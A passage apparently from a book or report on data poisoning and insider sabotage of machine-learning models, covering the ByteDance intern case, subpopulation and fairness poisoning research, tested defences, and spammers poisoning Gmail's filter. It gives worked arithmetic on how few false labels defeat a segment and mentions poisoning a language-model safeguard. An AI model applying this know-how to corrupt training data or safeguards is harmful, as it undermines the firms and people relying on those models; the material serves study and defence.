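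A firm might train each new model on the errors of its existing ones. If the existing models forecast a rise of 2.0 per cent for a stock that rose 2.3 per cent, the label for that example would be the remaining 0.3. A model trained on many such labels would learn to predict what the existing ones miss. If an employee replaced the labels with the full price changes, here 2.3, the new model would largely relearn the existing forecasts. This would be data poisoning, with almost the same effect as setting *d* to zero.

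The replacement labels would also be hard to recognise as false. Each is a genuine price change that matches market records, and is wrong only because the model was supposed to learn from something else.

Two Sigma stored its model parameters in an open database because they were too large for the protected code files. Training data is usually far larger, so it may be exposed in the same way. A firm can guard its code and still let many people edit the tables its models learn from. Approving a model before release would not protect the firm if it later retrains the model on a table that someone has altered since the approval.

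The two methods differ in how quickly they take effect and how easily the employee can hide them. A changed parameter affects the next forecast, and he can restore the old value within minutes if he fears discovery. Changed labels have no effect until the firm retrains the model. If he then corrects the labels, the model trained on the false ones stays the same, and an investigator who retrains it on the corrected table will get a different model.

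## The ByteDance intern accused of sabotaging model training

An employee who inflates a trading model's results needs that model to stay in use, whereas an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, allegedly wrecked a research team's attempts to train a model. ByteDance dismissed the intern, Tian Keyu, over the allegation in August 2024, and he has since admitted to part of it. He and the company disagree about how much he did and why, and some of his former colleagues accuse him of more than the company has.

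The allegations against Tian mostly concern code and running programs, and no published account includes a claim that he changed training examples. The case is therefore evidence of what an insider with a grievance may do rather than an example of data poisoning, though the Chinese press often calls it the "poisoning" incident.

### What ByteDance confirmed and denied

The story began in mid-October 2024 with rumours on Chinese social media that a trainee had injected code into a group of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train large models (Fortune, 2024). According to the rumours, the damage affected more than 8,000 GPUs and cost tens of millions of dollars.

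In a statement on 19 October, quoted by Futurism, ByteDance confirmed that an intern had "maliciously interfered with the model training tasks" of a research project in its commercial technology team. It denied that he had affected its commercial projects, online business or large models. It also called the rumoured figures seriously exaggerated and, according to DIGIT, said the intern had never worked in its AI Lab.

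In an internal disciplinary notice of 5 November, ByteDance wrote that Tian had tampered with the team's work in June and July 2024 because he was dissatisfied with how it allocated its resources. The company said the tampering had wasted a significant amount of those resources, according to Chen's article *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million in damages from ex-intern who sabotaged AI project*. ByteDance also reported him to his university and to two business associations that combat fraud.

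Later that month the company sued him in Beijing's Haidian District People's Court for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million), a further 20,000 yuan in expenses and a public apology. The sum is far below the rumoured tens of millions of dollars, but legal experts cited by TechNode thought it was in line with the direct losses, including wasted computing power.

Mo and Goh of Reuters wrote that the alleged attack targeted infrastructure for training large language models. But ByteDance had said its large models were not involved, and the projects that former colleagues later named were for generating images and video.

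The least certain claims from 2024 come from unnamed people. A company insider told the news service Yicai that Tian had repeatedly denied the accusation, blamed another intern and complained to the police that he had been defamed. The insider said this behaviour was the reason for the lawsuit. The unnamed head of an AI institution said the conflict was partly about technical direction, but ByteDance has not confirmed this.

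### The ruling and Tian's reply

The court awarded ByteDance 500,000 yuan for breach of contract but rejected its claim for 8 million yuan and its demand for an apology, according to 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026), an article from the news site Phoenix Tech. ByteDance's appeal was still pending in mid-October 2026.

The ruling has not been published, so the court's reasons are unknown. The court may have doubted the size of the loss, or found that the contract was the wrong basis for so large a claim. The total Tian owes is also unclear. According to 凤凰网科技's *被字节辞退实习生AI创业融资近3000万美元，叫板“AI教母”？* (2026), Bloomberg saw the ruling and reported that Tian must pay 500,000 yuan and also forfeit all his wages. Tian says the 500,000 yuan equals his three years of intern pay plus some of the company's legal costs, which suggests the wages are included.

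Tian gave his version in October 2026, first to Bloomberg and then on a podcast. He said that another intern had been taking colleagues' computing capacity and stopping their programs, and that the team's leader had not dealt with complaints. Tian had an AI model write a program that stopped or stalled this intern's jobs so that others could use the capacity. He accepts that this was wrong but calls it a "vigilante act". He denies blaming anyone else, and says he checked with the company and then went to the police to find out who was posting about him.

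Former colleagues answered with a long document, which 字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026), an article by a Chinese technology publication, compares with the other two accounts.

| | ByteDance's notice | Tian | Former colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | June and July 2024 | About five times in some ten days | March to late July 2024 |
| What he did | Wrote and altered code to attack training | Stopped or stalled programs by hand | Altered shared training software and one component model's parameters, and stopped runs |
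| Who was affected | One research project | One intern | Two projects, one of them a large team effort |
| Why | Dissatisfaction with the allocation of resources | To protect colleagues from that intern | His own project was short of computing power |

In all three accounts, Tian deliberately interfered with somebody's training runs. Each party has an interest in how the other details are told. ByteDance had reason to play down the damage in public and to emphasise it in court. Tian has reason to play down the episode because his new company has raised nearly $30 million. The colleagues want investors to be wary of him.

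The colleagues' document is the most detailed account, and several of them signed it by name. 凤凰网科技 checked the online profiles of three signers and found that they had worked at ByteDance and that two were joint first authors on one of the affected projects. They therefore probably witnessed the disruption, but this doesn't confirm that Tian caused all of it. No court is known to have ruled on their claims.

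The accounts of his motive overlap, even though Tian says he was never short of GPUs himself. He says he acted because a colleague was taking too much of a shared resource and the manager would not intervene, which is also a complaint about how the team allocated its resources.

The length of the disruption matters more, because it largely determines the cost. Suppose a team trains on 500 GPUs at $2 an hour each, and the program saves its progress every four hours. Someone who stops the run just before a save wastes 2,000 GPU-hours, or $4,000. Doing so five times wastes $20,000, less than 2 per cent of the $1.1 million ByteDance claimed. To waste the full amount, the person would have to make all 500 GPUs useless for about 46 days. This example is invented and leaves out staff time, but it suggests why a company that alleges two months of damage and a man who admits to ten days would name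 very different sums.

### How a sabotaged run differs from poisoned data

A training program compares the model's answers with the labels, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times. A model with one parameter is enough to show where somebody can interfere.

Suppose the bank with the 200 late-evening payments, ten of them fraudulent, trains its crude model in steps instead of dividing 10 by 200. The estimate starts at 0.5, and each step moves it part of the way towards the share of frauds in the data:

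new estimate = old estimate + *r* × (share of frauds − old estimate)

With *r* at 0.5, each step moves the estimate half the remaining distance to the correct value, 0.05. It goes to 0.275, then about 0.163, and after ten steps it is very close to 0.05. The table shows what happens if somebody interferes.

| What someone changes | Final estimate | What the bank notices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.050 | A normal run |
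| Stops the program after two steps | 0.163 | A run that ended early |
| Sets *r* to 2.2 in the code | 2.84 | Errors that grow at every step, and a meaningless result |
| Relabels three frauds as legitimate | 0.035 | A normal run |

Only the relabelling is data poisoning, because the program works correctly but learns the wrong answer from the altered data. Stopping the program leaves the bank without a usable model. Changing *r* also ruins the model, although the data is correct. A subtler change to the code could let the run finish but produce a slightly worse model, which would be harder to notice.

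The repairs differ too. The bank can restart a stopped program from its last saved state and replace altered code with a clean copy. But retraining on the relabelled payments would produce the same bad model, so the bank has to find the three false labels first.

In NIST's terms, someone who alters training software is using control of the source code. If the colleagues' claim about a component model's parameters is true, it describes model poisoning. Tian admits only to stopping another person's program, which fits neither description and is closer to ordinary computer sabotage.

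All of these changes can pass for accidents. Programs crash, and an engineer can easily choose too large a value for *r* by mistake. On a large cluster, as 凤凰网科技 explains, a fault on a few machines could come from the hardware, the data, the settings or the code, and the team has to test each possibility with new runs. If the fault is intermittent, a successful run after a change doesn't prove that the change fixed it. False labels are no easier to interpret, because a tired fraud investigator also produces them by mistake. The fault itself rarely shows whether someone caused it on purpose. A record of who made the change, and whether that person made similar ones, is much better evidence.

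Tian's colleagues say that training on the larger project, a video generator called Goku, at first broke down every day or two and later rarely ran for more than two or three hours. Staff in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle took turns watching it around the clock. According to the document, Tian attended the meetings where the team discussed possible causes, and adapted his attacks to what he heard.

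On 30 July 2024, a team member noticed altered code on one machine. Login records showed that only its owner and Tian had used it. Tian reportedly said he had wanted to study the code, and the team dropped the matter for the day because it had no further evidence. The next day a colleague found suspicious programs in Tian's personal folder, and the team compared them with the failures of the previous months. If this account is right, the team spent months looking for a technical cause, then identified a suspect within two days of checking the login records.

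### Who sabotages an employer's computers

The Secret Service and CERT, which sponsored the 2004 study of bank insiders by Randazzo and colleagues, published a companion study of sabotage in 2005. *Computer System Sabotage in Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, by Keeney, Kowalski and colleagues, examined 49 American incidents from 1996 to 2002. Nearly two-thirds of the victims were in information and telecommunications, and only 8 per cent were in banking and finance.

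Of the saboteurs, 86 per cent had technical jobs, most often as system administrators or programmers, whereas insiders who commit fraud are mostly non-technical staff with long service. Before the attack, 85 per cent of the saboteurs had a grievance, nearly always about work. Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84 per cent of the incidents.

Keeney and colleagues left out incidents in which the insider mainly wanted money or information, so grievances were bound to be the most common motive in the rest. Their study describes what angry saboteurs are like, but the last figure doesn't measure what share of all sabotage is due to anger. The study, like those on fraud, also misses incidents that victims kept quiet.

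By the time of the sabotage, 59 per cent of the insiders had left their jobs, and almost half of those had been fired. Dismissal was the most common trigger, ahead of disputes with an employer and demotions. Only 43 per cent of the insiders still had authorised access. In another 26 per cent of cases, the employer had not disabled the access of someone who had left.

A firm can prevent some of these attacks by closing accounts promptly, but this works less well against data poisoning. If an engineer scrambles some labels during her last week and the firm retrains its model a month later, the false labels will still be in the table even though her account is closed. In 27 per cent of the cases in the study, the insider had also taken technical steps in advance, such as planting destructive code or sabotaging backups.

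One of the incidents comes close to poisoning. An application developer who had lost his job just before Christmas got into his former employer's network with a colleague's password. Some weeks later, he replaced 4,000 pricing records with false ones. If the company had trained a pricing model on those records, the model would have learned from false data. He also reset every password on the network, which made the attack hard to miss. He received five months in prison.

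Before the attack, 80 per cent of the insiders in the study had attracted attention through behaviour such as lateness, arguments with colleagues or poor work, and 31 per cent had a disciplinary record. In 31 per cent of the cases, somebody else, usually a co-worker, knew about the insider's plans, intentions or activities.

The behavioural signs are too common to identify a saboteur. Suppose a firm has 1,000 employees, one of whom is planning sabotage, and a tenth of the honest ones are often late or quarrelsome. A manager who watched everyone with these habits would be watching about 100 honest people and might still miss the saboteur. A co-worker who reports a threat or a plan gives the firm something much more specific to check.

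Victims discovered 63 per cent of the sabotage attacks through an irregularity in the system or its information and 42 per cent through a system failure, with some overlap. The people who noticed were usually customers, supervisors or other staff outside the security team. System logs then helped to identify the culprit in 70 per cent of cases.

Like these insiders, Tian had a technical job and a grievance about work, and his colleagues say they caught him partly through login records. But the reports on the ByteDance case don't describe a dismissal or demotion that provoked him. He still had valid access, so closing the accounts of departing staff would not have stopped him.

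### Sabotage for revenge and for gain

Two American prosecutions from ordinary IT show how the motives can combine. Davis Lu, a software developer who sabotaged the systems of his employer, the manufacturer Eaton, acted out of grievance. Roger Duronio, who attacked the computers of the brokerage UBS PaineWebber, also had a grievance, but he had bet that the company's share price would fall as well. Insiders who act for money usually want to go unnoticed, as a credit-bureau employee who takes bribes does, but Duronio needed the damage to be large and public in order to profit from his bet.

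Prosecutors describe a recent case involving an AI company as Beijing's first criminal case over damage to an AI model, according to 星岛头条's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026), a Hong Kong news report. The man involved, an algorithm engineer named Wang, apparently had no wish to harm the company. He worked in a department that made short AI dramas. In the summer of 2024, the company told his department to move its files off a shared group of servers, which the department would no longer be allowed to use afterward.

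In September Wang logged in to the old servers with his existing account, started deleting another department's files, and went home. The deletion ran for 17 hours before anyone stopped it. The company lost 89 terabytes of data, and its AI training stopped. The lost data included training material that its games department had collected over years and models built in-house.

Wang said he thought nobody needed the files. But investigators found that he had agreed to let an acquaintance run a model on the company's machines without permission, and they concluded he was clearing space for it. In March 2026, a court sentenced him to five years and ten months in prison and ordered him to pay 204,000 yuan. He appealed and lost.

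Deleting training data counts as poisoning only if the attacker wants to change what a model learns, and Wang seems to have wanted only the storage space. The damage looks like revenge, though, so an investigator who started with a list of disgruntled employees could easily have overlooked him. Most of the evidence of his motive came from his messages to the acquaintance.

Wang's punishment was far heavier than Tian's, although the court ordered Wang to pay less. The cases aren't directly comparable, because Wang was convicted of a crime after destroying a large amount of data, while ByteDance brought a civil suit against Tian and no criminal charge against him has been reported.

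### The survey in which 29 per cent admitted sabotage

Angelo (2026), in *Gen Z workers are so fearful AI will take their job*, reports a 2026 survey in which 29 per cent of employees, and 44 per cent of those from Generation Z, admitted to sabotaging their company's AI strategy. The survey covered 2,400 office workers in the United States, Britain and the rest of Europe, half of them senior executives.

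It comes from Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses, and the research firm Workplace Intelligence. Writer has an interest in the subject, because companies worried about staff resistance may want help introducing AI. The published findings also include a warning that 60 per cent of executives are considering dismissing employees who refuse to adopt AI.

The survey's definition of sabotage is very broad. It includes refusing to use AI tools, which damages no system, as well as using unapproved AI tools and entering confidential information into public ones. The last two can be serious security breaches, but an employee who secretly uses a chatbot at work is more likely to be eager to use AI than opposed to it.

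Two of the reported behaviours are closer to the ordinary meaning of sabotage. Some employees tampered with performance reviews, and some deliberately produced poor work to make AI look less effective. Angelo doesn't give separate figures for either, so readers can't tell from the 29 per cent how many people did them.

None of the listed behaviours is data poisoning by itself. Deliberately poor work could become poisoning if the employer later trained a model on it and the employee intended to spoil that model. The resentful annotators in the survey by Grosse and colleagues came close to this, but unlike most office workers, they were labelling training data.

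The figures also only partly support the headline's claim that young workers sabotage AI because they fear for their jobs. Of those who admitted sabotage, 30 per cent gave this fear as a reason, or about 9 per cent of all employees surveyed. Almost as many, 28 per cent, cited the technology's security risks, and 26 per cent blamed a badly executed company strategy. Some of these employees may only have declined to use a tool they thought unsafe.

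## Making a model fail on one group of inputs

An attacker who wants the damage to last can confine it to one group of inputs, because a stopped training run is obvious within hours and a model trained on randomly scrambled labels makes mistakes everywhere. The experiment in which a model learned to mistake trucks for cars affected a whole class, but an attacker can also target a narrower group, such as claims from one garage or loan applicants from one town.

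Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020) formally defined this attack in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*. The work started as a paper for a 2019 workshop on AI in financial services, but the later experiments use photographs, film reviews and census records.

### How a segment attack works

The attacker in the study can add records to the training data but can't change existing ones. He never sees the training data or the finished model. He also can't alter the inputs the model later receives, so a planted trigger would be no use to him. But he has a second dataset of the same kind, and in most tests he knows what type of model the victim uses.

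The attacker first chooses a segment. He can pick it by features, such as all self-employed applicants under 30, or use a clustering program to find it. To cluster the examples, he trains his own model on the second dataset, records the numbers it computes internally for each example, and groups examples with similar numbers. Jagielski and colleagues usually made 100 clusters. A cluster need not match any category that a person would name. For example, one cluster of photographs contained older white men, with a few exceptions.

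He then takes records from the second dataset that belong to the segment, gives them all the same wrong label, and gets them into the victim's training data. The number he adds depends on the size of the segment. If the segment has 40 genuine training records and he adds 40 false ones, the poisoning ratio is 1. The study tested ratios of 0.5, 1 and 2. At a ratio of 2, two thirds of the segment's training records are false, even if the false records are a tiny share of the whole dataset.

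Two measures describe the result. Both compare the poisoned model with a clean one on new inputs:

target damage = error rate of the poisoned model − error rate of the clean model, inside the segment

collateral damage = the same difference, outside the segment

Suppose an attack raises the error rate of a lender's model from 10 to 45 per cent on florists and from 8 to 9 per cent on everyone else. The target damage is 35 percentage points and the collateral damage is 1 point. The attacker wants the target damage to be large and the collateral damage to be as near zero as possible.

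This is a targeted attack in the NIST sense if the segment is a single applicant, and an availability attack if the segment includes everybody.

### From 29 false labels to a 50-point drop

The clearest result comes from UTKFace, a collection of face photographs. The victim trained a large neural network on 7,000 of them to tell men from women. Without poisoning, the model was right 96.3 per cent of the time. One cluster had 29 photographs in the training data. The attacker added 29 similar photographs labelled with the wrong gender, about 0.4 per cent of the dataset. This lowered the model's accuracy on new photographs from that cluster by 50 percentage points.

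This was the worst-hit cluster of the 100, and the researchers identified it from the test photographs, which a real attacker would not have. The test set probably contained only about 25 photographs from the cluster, so the drop is about a dozen extra mistakes. The average drop over the ten worst clusters, 33 points, is a better guide to what an attacker who chose well could expect.

The table shows the average for the five worst clusters in each dataset at a poisoning ratio of 1, using the largest model tested.

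| Task | Accuracy of the clean model | False records added | Target damage | Collateral damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from a photograph (UTKFace) | 96.3% | 38 | 38.5 points | 2.9 points |
| Object in a picture (CIFAR-10) | 86.3% | 181 | 61.6 points | 1.3 points |
| Favourable or unfavourable film review (IMDB) | 91.3% | 136 | 12.9 points | 0.5 points |
| Income above $50,000 (Adult, US census data) | 83.7% | 45 | 34.3 points | 1.4 points |

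Jagielski and colleagues call these attacks extremely stealthy, but the collateral damage, though small in percentage points, applies to far more photographs than the target damage. The UTKFace test set had 6,054 photographs, of which about 33 would belong to a typical cluster. A target damage of 38.5 points would mean about 13 extra mistakes inside the cluster, and a collateral damage of 2.9 points would mean about 175 outside it. The model's overall error rate would rise from 3.7 to nearly 7 per cent, which a careful firm would notice. Some of that increase may be chance variation between training runs, since in one test the accuracy outside the clusters improved by 0.3 points. The attacks on film reviews were closer to being hidden, but they also did much less damage inside the clusters.

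Clusters were usually easier to damage than segments defined by features. In the census data, at a poisoning ratio of 2, the model's accuracy fell by an average of 37 points on the five worst clusters and 20 points on the five worst feature-based segments. One of those segments was Black women whose education ended with high school, for whom accuracy fell from 91.4 to 76.7 per cent.

The clusters probably did better because they follow distinctions that the model itself makes. On CIFAR-10, the average target damage for the five worst-hit clusters was 19 points when the clusters were based on the raw pictures and 33 points when they were based on a network's last layer. The attacker also benefits from knowing the victim's type of model. When the attacker made the clusters with a different type of network, the average damage to the ten worst-hit clusters at a ratio of 1 was about 16 points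 instead of 52.

The attacker can also adjust the false photographs pixel by pixel instead of only mislabelling them. On a small UTKFace model, this raised the average damage from 8 to 39 points, but each attack took over five hours, and a faster version didn't help against the large model. The technique relies on changing values smoothly, so the researchers did not try it on the census table, which contains categories such as occupation.

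### Which defences helped

Jagielski and colleagues tested five published defences, two of which are equivalent in this setting. That method, TRIM, trains a model, removes the examples it fits worst, and repeats. SEVER also removes outliers in rounds, but picks them by how much each example would change the model's parameters. The researchers gave both defences the exact number of false records, which no real firm would know.

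The results below are for four clusters of UTKFace photographs, a small model and a poisoning ratio of 2.

| Target damage without a defence | With TRIM | With SEVER |
|---|---|---|
| 48 points | −2 points | 17 points |
| 31 points | 6 points | 17 points |
| 29 points | 19 points | 18 points |
| 24 points | 26 points | 18 points |

The researchers rightly conclude that both defences are inconsistent, but their figures are more encouraging than that suggests. Across all three poisoning ratios, TRIM reduced the damage in nine of 12 tests and SEVER in 11. TRIM did much worse on film reviews, where it made no difference for the small model and reduced the damage by about 8 points for the large one.

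TRIM can also make the damage worse. Suppose a segment has 20 genuine records and the attacker adds 30 false ones. The model fits the false records because they are the majority, and it fits the genuine ones badly. TRIM then removes the genuine records as suspected poison and keeps the false ones.

The other two defences were spectral signatures, which also appeared in the hidden-trigger experiments, and activation clustering, which works on a similar principle. In one UTKFace test, activation clustering found every false photograph but removed a quarter of the training data, and the target damage fell only from 22 to 19 points. On film reviews, spectral signatures removed 15 per cent of the training data and found 13 per cent of the false reviews, about as many as deleting reviews at random would have found.

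Removing so much data can harm the people a defence should protect, because honest records from an unusual group tend to look like outliers. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) therefore recommends checking any such filter's false alarms separately within each legitimate group.

### When no automatic defence can work

Jagielski and colleagues also prove that some models have no defence. Their proof concerns a model that classifies inputs from nearby training points. The model divides all inputs into separate segments and gives each new input the more common label, counting only the training points in its segment.

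Suppose an insurer has 1,000 past claims, and the smallest segment is ten claims for cracked windscreens, all honest. An attacker adds ten similar claims labelled as fraud, so the insurer now has 20 windscreen claims, ten with each label. It would have the same 20 claims if the original ten had been fraudulent and the attacker had added ten labelled as honest. A program that has only the data can't tell these two cases apart, so it can do no better than guess which label is correct. If the attacker added an eleventh claim labelled as fraud, the model would label every windscreen claim fraudulent.

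The attack takes few false records because the attacker can pick the smallest segment. With 1,000 records in five segments, the smallest can't have more than 200, so 200 false records are always enough to create at least a tie. Real segments are rarely equal in size, so the attacker usually needs fewer. If the smallest kind of case makes up 1 per cent of all cases, 20 false records have a more than 99 per cent chance of being enough. More varied data tends to contain smaller segments, which reduces the number of false records the attacker needs.

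*Fragile Giants* (Gupta, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) extends the argument from the smallest segment to every segment, for an attacker who can change existing labels.

The proof assumes that what the model learns about one segment has no effect on the others. This is roughly true of nearest-neighbour models, which copy the labels of the most similar past cases. But a typical credit model learns from all borrowers that missed payments are a bad sign, and applies this to florists too. Neural networks probably fall in between. In the experiments, no segment fell to zero accuracy, even with twice as many false records as genuine ones.

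The proof also covers only defences that rely solely on the data. An insurer that doubts its 20 windscreen claims can phone the customers or ask the workshops for invoices. Jagielski and colleagues suggest a carefully checked set of test cases for the same purpose, but the insurer would have to guess in advance which segments someone might attack.

### Why some segments are easier to damage

In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks*, Rose, Suya and Evans (2023) studied what makes a group of inputs vulnerable. They used linear SVMs, which separate classes with a straight boundary, and counted how many false records an attacker needed to make the model misclassify at least half of a group.

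A gap in loss predicted how many false records the attacker needed, with a smaller gap meaning fewer records. Loss measures how badly a model fits its data. The attacker wants a target model that gets the segment wrong but is otherwise as good as possible, and the gap is that model's loss on the clean data minus the clean model's loss on the same data. Neither the size of the segment nor the clean model's accuracy on it was a good predictor.

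A hypothetical lender with 10,000 past loans shows why, if we use the number of mistakes as a stand-in for loss. The clean model makes 500 mistakes. Florists are at the edge of the data, so the best model that wrongly rejects them makes 540 mistakes in total. Plumbers are in the middle, among thousands of similar applicants, so any straight boundary that rejects them also rejects many others, and the best such model makes 900 mistakes. To get the lender to adopt that model, the attacker has to outweigh the honest records of all those other applicants.

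Two segments of the census data consist of women in clerical jobs with low incomes. They are similar in size, the clean model classifies both perfectly, and they differ only in the recorded family relationship. The attacker needed false records equal to 7 per cent of the training data (about 1,100) to make the model fail on the women listed as "not in family", but only 2 per cent (about 310) for those listed as "unmarried". A bank would struggle to predict this difference from a description of its customers.

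The link with the loss gap is partly a result of the method. The attack that Rose and colleagues used steers the victim's model towards a chosen target model, so a target that fits the clean data badly was bound to need more false records. On one segment, the attack took 87 false records with a well-chosen target and 647 with a poor one. They also tested only models with straight decision boundaries, and a more flexible model could reject plumbers without rejecting people with similar data.

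Investigators can't assume that a model was attacked just because it fails badly on one group. In the census results, the clean model already misjudged at least half of the people in 1,602 of the 4,338 low-income segments, though these segments can be very small.

### Larger models and newer systems

A flexible model should be easier to damage on one group of inputs, and Jagielski and colleagues found signs of this. On film reviews at a poisoning ratio of 2, the worst-hit cluster lost 20 points when they retrained only the last part of a language model and 51 points when they retrained all of it.

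Gupta and colleagues tested the effect of model size directly in 1,626 poisoning runs on the census data, internet comments that a model had to classify as toxic or not, and photographs of celebrities. At a ratio of 2, the target damage was higher for the largest model than for the smallest, on average by 89 per cent on the census data, 45 per cent on the comments and 22 per cent on the photographs.

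The difference between small and large models was greatest for medium-sized segments. On one such segment, 314 harmless comments that mentioned Buddhists, the smallest language model lost 2 points of accuracy and a larger one lost 82. With the largest segments, models of every size were affected about equally.

The smallest segments of comments and photographs lost only 4 and 9 points on average, whereas 29 false labels did a lot of damage in the face photographs. The difference may come from how the groups were defined. Gupta and colleagues defined their segments by features such as hair colour or the subject of a comment, while the 29 photographs belonged to a cluster. Inputs that share a feature people can name may not form a group in the model.

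Gupta and colleagues also found more damage in larger segments, whereas Rose and colleagues found no link with size. The two teams measured different things. Gupta and colleagues corrupted the same share of each segment, so large segments received many more false labels. Rose and colleagues counted how many false records were needed to reach a fixed level of damage.

The census results are probably the most relevant to a bank. A segment with 3 per cent of the training data could lose up to 80 points in the census experiments, against about 35 for comments and 25 for photographs. Gupta and colleagues suspect this is because a table lists each person's education and ethnicity directly, while a model has to infer hair colour from pixels. Loan applications and insurance claims are tables too. The paper describes the census dataset as being about people with loans, but the models predict income,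 and none of these experiments shows what would happen to a real lender.

Researchers have since applied segment attacks to other systems. *Spattack* (2025) targets groups of users in recommender systems that learn from data kept on users' devices. *(A)iSpy* (2026) describes an attack from inside compromised training infrastructure. Overall accuracy stays the same, and the model passes its usual checks. In *Rapid Poison* (2026), a poisoned safeguard for language models wrongly flagged 78 per cent of harmless questions on chosen subjects, such as law or econometrics, and 5 per cent of those on other subjects.

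### What a fraudster and a saboteur would do with it

A fraudster wants the model to make mistakes in his favour, so he needs a segment he can join, for example by registering a business in a particular trade or taking his damaged cars to a particular garage. The feature-based method is therefore more useful to him than clustering. A cluster may be easier to damage, but if nobody can describe it, he can't easily make sure his next claim falls into it.

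A saboteur doesn't have to belong to the segment he targets. If he wants to hurt his employer, he can teach the model to reject the customers the company least wants to lose. If he only wants a failure that is hard to explain, he can target a cluster with no obvious description.

The thief and the saboteur also need the model to make opposite mistakes, which affects how many records each must add. In the bank's crude scoring model, the thief needed 51 honest purchases to bring a segment of 200 from 5 per cent to just under the 4 per cent threshold. Suppose the bank's most profitable customers are business travellers, and two of their last 200 flight bookings were fraudulent, which gives them a score of 1 per cent. A saboteur who adds seven bookings labelled as fraud raises the score to 9/207, or 4.3 per cent, and the bank blocks all these customers' bookings.

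The saboteur had to move the score further but needed far fewer records, because a low threshold lets a few false fraud records outweigh many honest payments. The proof by Jagielski and colleagues assumes a majority vote instead, where the attacker has to add as many records as there are genuine ones. The low threshold makes a fraudster's task harder. If half of the 200 purchases in his segment were fraudulent, he would need 2,301 extra honest ones to get the score below 4 per cent, so he would do better to choose a segment that the bank only just blocks.

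Most of the published experiments fit a saboteur better than a fraudster. In them, the attacker adds records to a segment with the opposite of its most common label. In nearly every segment of a bank's payments, the most common label is "legitimate", so this attack would teach the model to flag legitimate payments as fraud. A fraudster would have to reverse the attack, adding records labeled "legitimate" to a segment with so much known fraud that its payments are blocked.

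A fraudster also stops caring about accuracy once his own claims pass. Target damage counts every mistake in the segment, including rejections of honest customers, which earn him nothing. A model could have a target damage of 40 points and still flag all of his claims.

### Poisoning a credit model to make it discriminate

A saboteur can also choose a group that the law protects, such as women or an ethnic minority. The firm then risks lawsuits and fines as well as lost customers. *Exacerbating Algorithmic Bias through Fairness Attacks* (Mehrabi, Naveed and colleagues, 2020) mentions both sabotage and fraud as motives. An attacker might make a government agency's model look unfair to discredit it, or bias credit or loan decisions for personal profit.

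One common test of bias is the ratio of the rates at which two groups get the favourable outcome. Solans, Biggio and Castillo (2020), in *Poisoning Attacks on Algorithmic Fairness*, designed an attack on this ratio. If a lender approves 60 per cent of men and 54 per cent of women, the ratio is 54/60, or 0.9. If poisoned data lowers the approval rate for women to 42 per cent, the ratio falls to 0.7. Under the four-fifths rule of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of discrimination. The rule is about hiring, but the same arithmetic works for loans. Solans and colleagues tested their attack on invented data and on records used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, not on credit data. They report large effects on fairness but not on overall accuracy.

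*Adversarial Bias* (Chan and Tong, 2025) uses credit data. The training set is 800 of the 1,000 borrowers in the German Credit dataset, each labelled as having good or bad credit, and gender is one of the features. The attack first trains its own model. It then picks real borrowers of one gender for whom this model's answer differs from the one the attacker wants, and adds copies of them labelled with the attacker's answer. It repeats this for both genders until the attacker's budget is used up, so that a model trained on the data increasingly decides by gender alone.

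They compared this with random anchoring, an attack by Mehrabi and colleagues that picks a borrower at random and adds close copies with the same gender and the opposite label. The table shows the results when each attacker adds as many false borrowers as there are genuine ones. The gap is the difference between the shares of men and women who get a given outcome. The random anchoring figures are for the version that selects the most unfair result.

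| Type of model | Random anchoring: change in accuracy | Random anchoring: change in gap | Chan and Tong: change in accuracy | Chan and Tong: change in gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | −6.5 points | +4.6 points | −41.0 points | +27.3 points |
| Logistic regression | −6.5 points | +37.2 points | −23.5 points | +78.2 points |
| Decision tree | −10.0 points | −4.1 points | −21.5 points | +63.7 points |
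| Nearest neighbours | −1.5 points | −8.3 points | −18.5 points | +15.2 points |

The newer attack produces much more bias, but at this budget it is hardly stealthy. A lender would not use a model that had suddenly lost between 18 and 41 points of accuracy. Chan and Tong say that the attack preserves overall performance, but these figures don't support that. They also tested smaller budgets, where the attack adds less bias and reduces accuracy less. The older attack looks more dangerous against logistic regression, which lenders have long used for credit scores. It widened the gap by 37 points and lowered accuracy by 6.5 points, or 13 more mistakes among the 200 test borrowers. Against a decision tree or nearest neighbours, it slightly reduced the gap.

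The researchers appear to have treated bad credit as the favourable outcome in this experiment. They count 30 per cent of borrowers as having the favourable outcome, but in the original dataset 70 per cent have good credit and 30 per cent bad. The size of the gap is the same either way, but a reader could easily mistake which gender the attack would harm.

A real lender would also be harder to attack, because both attacks rely on a model that takes each borrower's gender as an input, and US law forbids lenders to use sex in scoring credit. A saboteur would have to use features correlated with sex, such as occupation. The experiment on face photographs suggests that this is possible. Its model received only pixels, yet when Jagielski and colleagues attacked people of one ethnicity and age group, the model's accuracy for them fell from 100 to 60 per cent. The drop was exactly 40 points at all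 three poisoning ratios, so the test set may have included only a few of these people.

Solans and colleagues point out that the same bias can arise by accident, for example when annotators keep making the same mistake about people with a certain skin colour.

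## Spammers, business rivals and protesters

Outsiders can poison a company's model if it learns from material that strangers send in or publish. Email users tell their provider which messages are spam, antivirus companies collect suspicious files from anyone, and developers of chatbots and image generators copy text and pictures from the web. The people who exploit this usually have motives other than theft or a grievance against an employer, such as getting their advertising delivered, hurting a competitor, deterring companies from using their work or influencing what chatbots tell people.

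### Spam reported as legitimate email

Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports. Bursztein (2018), who led Google's research on abuse, writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that advanced spammer groups regularly tried to corrupt the filter by reporting huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

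This is a first-hand account of attacks on a working model, but it is very short. Bursztein doesn't say how many false reports there were, how Google noticed them, or whether any attempt got more spam delivered.

The spammers wanted to get their advertisements past the filter. Suppose a simple filter has records of 1,000 emails advertising a certain pill, 900 of which users marked as spam. It blocks an email if at least half of the similar ones were spam. A spammer sends more copies to accounts he controls and reports each one as legitimate. After 801 reports, the spam share falls to 900/1,801, just under half, and his advertisements start to reach real users' inboxes.

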